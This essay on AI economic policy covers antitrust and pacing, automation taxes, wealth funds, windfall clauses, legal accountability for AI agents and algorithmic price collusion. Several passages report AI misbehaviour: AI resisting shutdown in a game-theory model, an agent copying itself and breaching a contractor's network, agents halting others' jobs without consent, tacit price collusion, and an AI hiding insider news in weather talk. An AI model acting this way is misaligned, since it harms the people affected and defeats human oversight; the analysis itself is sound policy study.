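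In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump, compares an AI regulator to the DMV, the state office where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicts long waits for approval. Congress could reduce the risk of delay by letting a company go ahead unless the regulator objected by a deadline. Antitrust law already handles large mergers this way. Companies notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

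Sacks's other objection, that China would not accept the same limits, is harder to answer. Amodei estimates that the American lead is usually no more than six to 12 months. If each new generation of American models were delayed by three months and Chinese labs kept their current pace, the lead would be gone within two to four generations. Chinese labs might slow down too, since they learn partly from American models and Amodei would keep the export controls on chips. But Chinese state media already see pacing as an attempt to hold China back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That makes a matching slowdown in China less likely, so American legislators would have to decide how much of the lead they were willing to give up.

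### A new rule or a new application?

The first step in the four-step argument is to identify the assumption that Section 1 depends on, which is that competition over better products usually does more good than harm. This holds for most products partly because a company that hurts people has to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to be careful even when it hurries.

AI could remove that condition if a single model could do harm that its maker could not pay for or that nobody could reverse. The attack on Hugging Face caused little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He knows the technology well, and his forecast is enough to justify preparation, but it does not yet show that the condition has gone.

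Whether existing antitrust law is enough depends on what the labs want to do. Sharing warnings is an ordinary application of that law, and the agencies could confirm this in a few pages. For a private agreement to pause, Congress would have to adjust the Sherman Act, because *Professional Engineers* leaves courts very little room to approve one. Compulsory testing would not require changing the Act, and would extend to AI what Congress already requires for drugs and aircraft. Only the waiting period in Amodei's plan is clearly a new rule of competition, because it would limit how fast a company may improve its product even after it has passed its tests.

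If the evidence eventually justifies a slowdown, a statute would be better than a waiver. A statute would bind labs that refused to join a private pause, and it would leave the decision to people voters can remove. The waiver's main attraction is speed, but an exemption strong enough to protect a real pause from private lawsuits would almost certainly need an act of Congress too.

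## Proposals for taxing and sharing the gains from automation

Slowing AI development would give people more time to adjust, but it would not determine who gets the money once machines do most of the work. Governments already share income through taxes and benefits, but they raise most of their revenue by taxing people's work, so higher rates alone may not be enough.

### How revenue falls when income moves to capital

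Between October 2025 and April 2026, individual income taxes supplied 53 percent of US federal revenue, payroll taxes 32 percent and corporate income taxes only 6 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*. Suppose three quarters of individual income tax falls on wages, and workers receive 57 percent of national income. The government then collects almost three times as much from a dollar of wages as from a dollar of capital income. This table shows what happens as income moves to capital, if total income and tax rates stay the same:

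| Revenue (today's total = 100) | Labor gets 57% of income | Labor gets 52% | Labor gets 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labor | 72 | 66 | 38 |
| Taxes on capital | 19 | 21 | 31 |
| Tariffs and other revenue | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 78 |

If labor's share fell to 30 percent, which Albrecht considers possible, the government would lose more than a fifth of its revenue just as more people needed help. But automation would presumably make the economy grow. If total income doubled, revenue would rise by 56 percent even with the shares in the last column. Programs that depend on payroll taxes would do worse than the budget as a whole. OpenAI has warned that Social Security is at risk for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*.

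The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, thinks the worry is overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that displaced workers will find other jobs. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) calculates that labor's share would have to drop from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue fell. Similarly, the table shows that income growth of 4.3 percent would offset that drop. Labor's share of US business income took about 25 years to fall by six points, so a sudden collapse in revenue looks unlikely. A slower decline could still leave the government unable to pay for growing benefits.

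Capital income can also escape tax while companies are investing heavily. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, corporate tax revenue fell by 24 percent while revenue from income and payroll taxes rose, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026*. A 2025 law that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment probably explains much of the fall.

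### Taxing capital, consumption or the machines

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper of policy ideas it calls "early and exploratory". The paper suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, on corporate income or on lasting profits from AI, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor", as Fortune (2026) reported. Shareholders and profitable companies would pay, and the money would help keep Social Security and health programs running.

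Most economists would rather not tax automation itself. Suppose a machine can do a job for $60 and a person can do it for $70. A $15 tax on the machine makes the company hire the person, so the work costs $10 more and the government collects nothing. A tax on what customers buy could raise money without changing whether the company uses the machine or the person. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this result in 1971, under idealized conditions.

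Taxing AI use would also be awkward in practice. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to a price of $10 per million, but it would double the price once competition had pushed it down to $1. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend distinguishing final services from productive investment. A government could then tax an AI tutor that a family pays for, but not the AI that a drug company uses in research.

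The case against an automation tax is weaker when workers can't easily find new jobs and the government can't fully compensate them. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that a US tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value could be worthwhile. The US already taxes labor more heavily than machines. In 2020, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated the rates at more than 25 percent for labor and about 5 percent for equipment and software. Congress could reduce that gap without having to define a robot by cutting payroll taxes and spreading deductions for equipment over more years.

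In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes as labor income shrinks. Such taxes would apply when the owner of a robot factory buys a yacht, but not when the owner buys more robots. If autonomous AI systems eventually produced most economic value and used a growing share of resources, taxing human consumption might no longer raise enough revenue. They treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like fishing. Taxing more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

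Another advantage of consumption taxes is that companies can't move their customers as easily as their profits. An AI company can register its software in a low-tax country, and although it can't move an existing data center, it can build the next one abroad. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinational companies, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups from important parts of it, and most frontier labs are American.

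### A public wealth fund

OpenAI's best-known idea is a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. No condition has to be met before the fund starts, so it could begin before anyone lost a job. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's paper doesn't specify who would pay for it. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. If companies paid in newly issued shares and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after 28.

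Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue immediately transfer 50 percent of their stock to a government fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. Schena (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock. Companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

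A thousand dollars is less than a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would take a fund about twelve times as large as paying everyone $1,000 a year. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $70 billion, and paying out 5 percent of it each year would give each American about $10.

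Norway has a much larger fund, worth about $300,000 per citizen. Its government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, or roughly $9,000 per citizen, on public services instead of individual checks. The fund invests only abroad and may own at most 10 percent of any listed company, so the Norwegian government has little reason to favor particular firms.

If the American government owned half of every AI lab, it would lose money by blocking a dangerous model and gain if the labs stopped competing and raised their prices. Sanders's bill would also give it votes and board seats. The American Action Forum warns that government ownership protects established companies. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Non-voting shares would reduce this conflict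 of interest but not remove it, because the government would still want its investment to do well.

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. This is a good reason not to rely on dividends for rent and food, since people might lose both their jobs and part of their dividends in an ordinary crash. But AI shares are quite good insurance against AI taking people's jobs, because they would probably be worth most if that happened.

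### Wage insurance, capital accounts and income support

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's June essay ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. The government would pay for most of them. At about 5 percent unemployment, it would offer wage insurance, investment accounts and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them. At about 10 percent, it would automatically extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, it would provide long-term income support at a common level, not tied to each person's old wage. Anthropic lists basic income and wealth funds as options for that stage but does not yet endorse them.

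Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. A former US program paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Someone whose pay fell from $55,000 to $45,000 could get $5,000 a year. Anthropic cites evidence that wage insurance paid for itself because people returned to work sooner, but reports less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Wage insurance also depends on other jobs being available. Anthropic warns that in a permanently automated economy, such measures could do harm by tying income more closely to employment.

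The accounts would build on a 2025 law under which the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to extend these accounts to adults and let people withdraw money for retraining. The accounts can now hold only index funds, but Anthropic says in its summary of the proposals that they should also be able to hold stakes in AI companies. At 5 percent a year above inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't compensate people who soon lose their jobs permanently.

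Income support would cost far more. Giving every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly what the federal government collected in total in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Amodei suggests taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, and expects fast growth to make income support affordable. At today's level of income, those taxes could not raise anywhere near $4.1 trillion a year.

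Unemployment is also a poor trigger, because the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In a labor force of 170 million with 5 percent unemployed, if ten million more people lost their jobs and half of them gave up looking, the official rate would be 8.2 percent, still below Anthropic's second level. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* suggests watching hiring and labor force participation instead. Anthropic would watch participation and wages too, but gives no thresholds for them. The term "historical peaks" is also vague, since US unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933.

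### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Shareholders would pay, and the money would benefit humanity broadly. The promise should be cheap to make early, while nobody knows which company, if any, will earn that much.

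An example schedule in the group's 2020 report asks for nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of the next portion. World output is now around $120 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe:

- 1% × ($1,200 billion − $120 billion) ≈ $11 billion
- 20% × ($2,000 billion − $1,200 billion) = $160 billion

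The total of $171 billion is about $21 for each person on Earth. It could do much more if it went to the poorest first, as Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* proposes.

A company might avoid the Windfall Clause by paying money to shareholders before the obligation applied. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends good-faith terms to prevent this, and warns that companies could violate competition law by loudly encouraging rivals to sign. A former equity analyst, commenting on *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, thinks investors might well prefer companies that had not signed, which would make the most generous companies less likely to win.

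No frontier lab has publicly signed a windfall clause. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but this doesn't bind the company's other shareholders. OpenAI adopted something similar to a windfall clause in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything beyond that for its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing it, and the most important concerned safety.

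Under the new arrangement, OpenAI's nonprofit will probably get more if the company is moderately successful, but it could get much less if profits become enormous, which is the case the windfall clause was meant to cover. OpenAI's experience also shows that a company can give up such a promise when it needs to raise money, long before any windfall arrives. A windfall tax would be harder to abandon, but it would usually benefit only the country that collected it.

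### Income without power

These payments would not necessarily restore the bargaining power that people lose when nobody needs their work. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund of invested oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it from about $2,050 to $1,022 to help with a budget deficit, and the state's highest court ruled that he could. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Walker's successor won in 2018 after promising larger payments, but the legislature kept setting the amount each year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

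Alaskans can at least vote out their legislators, and their politicians argue about the dividend constantly. But Alaskans can't withhold anything the state needs, as the dockworkers could. If people depended on such a payment for most of their income, a government could discourage them from protesting by threatening to cut it.

Owning assets gives people an income that doesn't depend on each year's budget, but they can sell those assets. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs quickly and cheaply, and a small group ended up owning much of the economy. A 1971 US law gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional companies but barred them from selling the shares for at least 20 years.

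Governments can also take assets. In 2010 Hungary told people with private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their savings to the state, and almost all of them did.

Shareholder votes could give people some power over AI companies, but an index fund's managers normally cast those votes. Under Sanders's bill, the government would cast them. Legislators who want shared ownership to give citizens bargaining power could let account holders vote directly and restrict share sales for a long time. Even then, account holders would depend on courts to enforce their rights against a government that might no longer need its citizens.

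### Countries with no AI industry

Nearly two million people in the Philippines work in call centers and other outsourced services. If American AI replaced them, the Philippines would lose their income taxes while most of the profits went to American companies. The funds proposed by OpenAI and Sanders would pay only Americans. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives avoiding a wider gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag as one aim of sharing profits.

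A country can charge value-added tax on AI services that its people buy from abroad, as many already do for other digital services. Special taxes on foreign technology companies are riskier. Canada scrapped one in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country with savings can also buy shares in AI companies, and Norway's fund already owns large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft. That doesn't help governments with no savings, and many of them would have trouble delivering aid even if others paid for it. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection.

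### Company motives and laws passed so far

Critics called OpenAI's paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune (2026). A public wealth fund would be convenient for AI companies, because it would give every voter a financial reason to want the companies' shares to rise. Anthropic had earlier published a list of ideas, not necessarily its own positions, in which taxes on automation might begin in a moderate scenario, but its June framework mentions levies on AI use only for the most severe scenario. Until that scenario arrived, most of the cost would fall on taxpayers in general.

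Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" and committed $200 million when it released the framework, though Fortune (2026) found few details. That is about 60 cents per American, so it might pay for research but not for income support. Windfall Trust proposes a better test: whether Anthropic gives shares to the public when it sells stock on the open market. The company had filed the paperwork for a sale but had not promised to do this.

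By December 2026, legislators had passed only measures loosely related to these proposals. The US accounts for children are law, but they do not include AI company shares. South Korea reduced a tax credit for automation equipment in 2017. Newspapers called this the first robot tax, but it only reduced a subsidy. California passed laws in 2026 to protect workers from AI-related job losses and surveillance, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026), but these laws did not tax automation.

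Sanders's bill has been in the Senate Finance Committee since June 18, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Canada and Britain created state investment funds in 2026 to support domestic industry rather than to replace wages. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, and no law requires it to share the returns with the public.

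## Rules for markets in which AI agents compete

Taxes and public funds can share out what markets produce, but they have much less effect on which behavior markets reward. Some writers fear that markets full of AI agents will reward the wrong behavior, because a competitor that spends money on anything except winning will lose to one that doesn't.

### Whether competition destroys what people value

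The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He suggested that people evolved activities such as music, humor and sport partly to show off their health and intelligence. Digital minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities. Minds that gave up such activities could use the resources they saved to make more copies of themselves, and would outnumber the rest. The economy might keep growing with nobody left to enjoy the results. Bostrom thought preventing this would take a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, though not necessarily a world government.

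In *AI Governance* (2022), the political scientist Allan Dafoe applies similar reasoning to companies and states, and calls the result value erosion. Whenever safety, privacy, equality or anything else of value reduces performance in a high-stakes contest, rivals feel pressure to give it up. In one of Dafoe's examples, Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook had its own reasons to oppose a breakup, so claims about competitive pressure need checking too.

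A company can also fall behind its rivals without losing everything. Suppose two companies each start with $1 billion and earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests all its profit, while the other reinvests four fifths and spends the rest on public parks. After 50 years the first has $117 billion and the second has $47 billion. The second company's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 29 percent, but it can keep paying for parks as long as the law protects its property. That protection helps a company less if it has to match its rivals' prices. If its rivals earn 3 percent on sales and its costs are 5 percent higher than theirs, it will lose money on every sale.

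Regulation can solve that problem by making every competitor bear the same cost. In 1918 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping goods across state lines if they were made with child labor, so a state that banned child labor risked losing factories to one that didn't. Congress set a national standard in 1938. Customers can also pay for what they value. Roughly four in ten American laying hens now live outside cages, up from fewer than one in ten in 2012, partly because shoppers wanted cage-free eggs and partly because states such as California banned the sale of any others.

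Both protections depend on people having votes and money. To the objection that competition and new technology have mostly been good for people so far, Dafoe replies that farming did not obviously improve the lives of the first farmers, and that industry may have improved people's lives because it made human labor more valuable. If AI ends the need for that labor, competition might stop benefiting people, as writers on gradual disempowerment also fear.

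*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an extreme case, a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutants" copy themselves too much, and the market can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on the mutants escaping detection, so rules that help buyers identify and inspect machines could matter a great deal.

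### Property and contract between programs

In 1988 the computer scientist Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running computer systems as markets. They called these systems agoric, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would own computing resources and charge each other for services. They would bid for processor time and pay rent for storage. A program could send a request to another program but could not read or alter that program's contents, so it would have to offer something in return for a service.

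Miller and Drexler compared markets in which programs compete with natural ecosystems. An animal can often gain by eating another, so evolution produces predators. In a market that prevents theft and force, a program grows by doing something that others will pay for. The comparison is a good answer to the simplest version of value erosion, because it shows that what competition selects for depends on the rules. But the programs still serve whoever has money, so such a market doesn't help people who have none.

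Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, recommends that advanced AI consist of many systems with limited powers that check each other, much as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. Someone who hires an agent can choose it carefully, inspect it, restrict what it may do, reward good work and monitor the results. Each precaution has gaps that the others may cover.

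Suppose a grocer's AI agent pays another agent $500 to monitor a cold store. The monitoring agent wrongly turns off a freezer, and $20,000 of food spoils. If the two agents had arranged for a neutral party to hold a $5,000 deposit, the grocer would receive the deposit and lose the other $15,000. The monitoring agent might also lose future customers, unless it could start again under a new name. A $20,000 deposit would cover the grocer's whole loss, but an agent with 1,000 such customers would have to lock up $20 million. The contract also wouldn't compensate a shopper who got sick from thawed fish and had never agreed to it.

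### Letting AI systems own property and sue

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that human-level AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, as corporations can. In the cold-store case, the monitoring AI itself would be liable for the damage, and the grocer could sue it. If the AI had saved $8,000 from earlier jobs, the grocer would recover that and bear the remaining $12,000. The AI could also sue a grocer who refused to pay its $500 fee for good work.

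But their main aim is to prevent violence between people and AI. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so the AI has reason to resist. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve this, because it benefits AI at people's expense, and people might later withdraw it.

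Trade benefits both sides, but only if they can rely on each other. An honest sale gives the buyer and the seller 3 points each. When nobody enforces the sale, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 points and the seller gets nothing. If the seller can sue, a cheating buyer has to pay the price plus some legal costs and ends up with only 2 points. Honest trade is then the better choice, and after 1,667 sales each side has earned more than the 5,000 points from a successful attack.

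Salib and Goldstein say that valuing future gains less would generally just mean more sales were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each sale is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/*d* points, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 percent. With one sale a day, each side would have to value a gain a year away at more than about 80 percent of the same gain today. A one-in-a-thousand chance of attack before each sale would also make striking first better. Even if both sides are patient, each does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Contract rights might help preserve peace between people and AI systems that already trust each other, but would do much less to create that trust.

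They also assume that courts can still punish an AI. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what happens when they can't. An AI that cared nothing for people but wanted their zinc might limit its theft if they could flee to a rival AI, or if it was patient and wanted them to keep producing. If it had no long-term interest in them, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until it paid in advance. Each situation is worse for people than the one before. The argument depends on the AI wanting something people produce. If its own robots could mine zinc more cheaply, it might want only the land.

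Property rights for AI could make value erosion worse. An AI doesn't need food or a pension, so it could reinvest nearly everything it earned and eventually outbid people for land and energy. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still have a comparative advantage in some work even after AI became better at all of it. People could then still trade with AI, but they might not earn enough to live on.

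### Making a person or company answer for each agent

Hadfield and Koh describe giving agents assets as one possible way to make them accountable. The other is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that other agents could check automatically before making a deal. In the cold-store case, the registry would show which company the monitoring agent belonged to. The grocer could then sue that company, which would owe the full $20,000 if a court held it liable.

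A company whose AI agent makes a harmful mistake might argue that it could not have foreseen it. As Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. An owner who only tells an agent to make $1 million may foresee little of what it does. Legislators could make owners liable anyway, but some owners would register their agents through companies with no assets. Requiring owners to buy insurance, as most drivers must, would help with that.

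Liability also gives owners a reason to check their agents. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies can profit from deploying agents nobody has verified, because other people bear much of the risk. If checking a job costs $200 and prevents an average of $1,000 in harm to others, a company that cares only about profit will skip the check unless it has to pay for that harm.

It may be hard to work out which AI agent caused a harm. *How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel, gives a hypothetical example in which someone accepts an AI app's offer to speed up their home internet. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the rest say they acted properly.

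The article proposes "A-corps", companies that AI systems run and identified people own. Every official act, such as signing a contract or spending money, would need the company's digital certificate. The AI managers would have reason to choose carefully who could use it, because the company could lose the computing power they need if they chose badly. An A-corp would have both a human owner and assets that a court can seize. But an agent can break into a network without signing anything, so the law would probably also have to stop cloud providers from running agents that lack a certificate.

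*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also considers keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy. If agents traded in a currency that they couldn't freely exchange for dollars, a crash in their markets would do less damage elsewhere. But the grocer would need compensation in dollars to replace the food.

Requiring a registered and insured owner would help the grocer more than the other designs and change the law least, because companies already register and employers are already liable for much of what their employees do. Property rights for AIs make more sense as preparation for systems that no owner can control, if anyone builds such systems.

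### Experiments with agents that share resources

Markets can also work badly when agents keep their contracts but fail to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several people with teams in which each person had a separate agent. In one test, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't. In larger teams, many agents never did anything.

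Models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A rule against it might therefore make the group less productive, though people would have good reason to want their jobs protected.

Small changes to the rules sometimes helped a lot. When agents placed group food orders or booked trips, the agent that checked out often hadn't yet seen a message with someone's special request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with Claude Opus 5, and 46 percent succeeded with the rules unchanged. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded. Letting only a lead agent check out barely helped.

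These results don't show that markets need a central planner. The people in the tests had goals that allowed sensible compromises, whereas real competitors may not want to share an agent or tell it their plans. But a platform could require every agent to read its messages before buying anything.

Agents built on the same model may also get in each other's way by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete with shared resources. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6 completed jobs to 7.25 with one model, and from about 5 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number helped one of these models much less and made the other do worse. A third model made the same choice whatever number it got.

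### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents may coordinate to keep prices high. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later found that agents built on language models did the same without instructions to collude.

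A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose two sellers of the same product share a profit of $100 a day at a high price. A seller that undercuts the other gets the whole $100 for one day. The other then cuts its price too, and neither earns anything after that. If δ is the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, keeping the price high is better when

50 / (1 − δ) > 100

which means that δ must be above 0.5. With *n* sellers it must be above 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 for ten sellers. Fast software makes the condition easier to meet. If a rival can respond within minutes, undercutting brings only a few minutes of extra profit, and almost nobody values money much less for arriving a few minutes later.

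High prices are not inevitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that they are harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs eventually brought prices close to cost. Language models kept prices high when they were given the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. When they were given only a summary and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 periods, competition between identical agents pushed prices toward cost.

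Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German gas stations, which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations were using the software, so the result is less certain than an experimental one would be.

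These findings are a problem for antitrust law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. Competitors may legally watch and match each other's prices if each decides separately. This rule was easier to accept when sellers usually had to talk to keep prices high, which left evidence such as witnesses and emails. In 2015 the Justice Department prosecuted a poster seller who had agreed with rivals to coordinate prices through software. In 2024 it sued RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Both cases involved a link between competitors that a court could examine. If each seller buys its own agent and the agents learn to keep prices high, there may be no such link.

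Agents might also communicate in ways that people can't detect. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and another AI correctly understood this as a warning.

The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order sellers to ignore each other's prices, because any rational seller takes them into account. That objection is weaker for software, since a regulator could order a company to change what its agent sees or how often it sets prices. Such a rule would be new, because it would govern how an independent seller reaches its price, and it would be hard to write. When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one agent, the rival could set a high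 price and the first agent would learn to charge a little less, leaving both prices above cost. They concluded that auditors need to examine how a company uses an agent, as well as the agent's instructions and underlying model. Regulators might therefore test pricing agents in simulated markets, though they could not try every combination of competitors.

Existing law helps somewhat, because regulators can block mergers that would leave a market with only a few sellers, where high prices are easiest to maintain. Buyers could also use agents that compare every seller, which would make it more profitable for sellers to undercut each other. But *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents without agreeing to do so.
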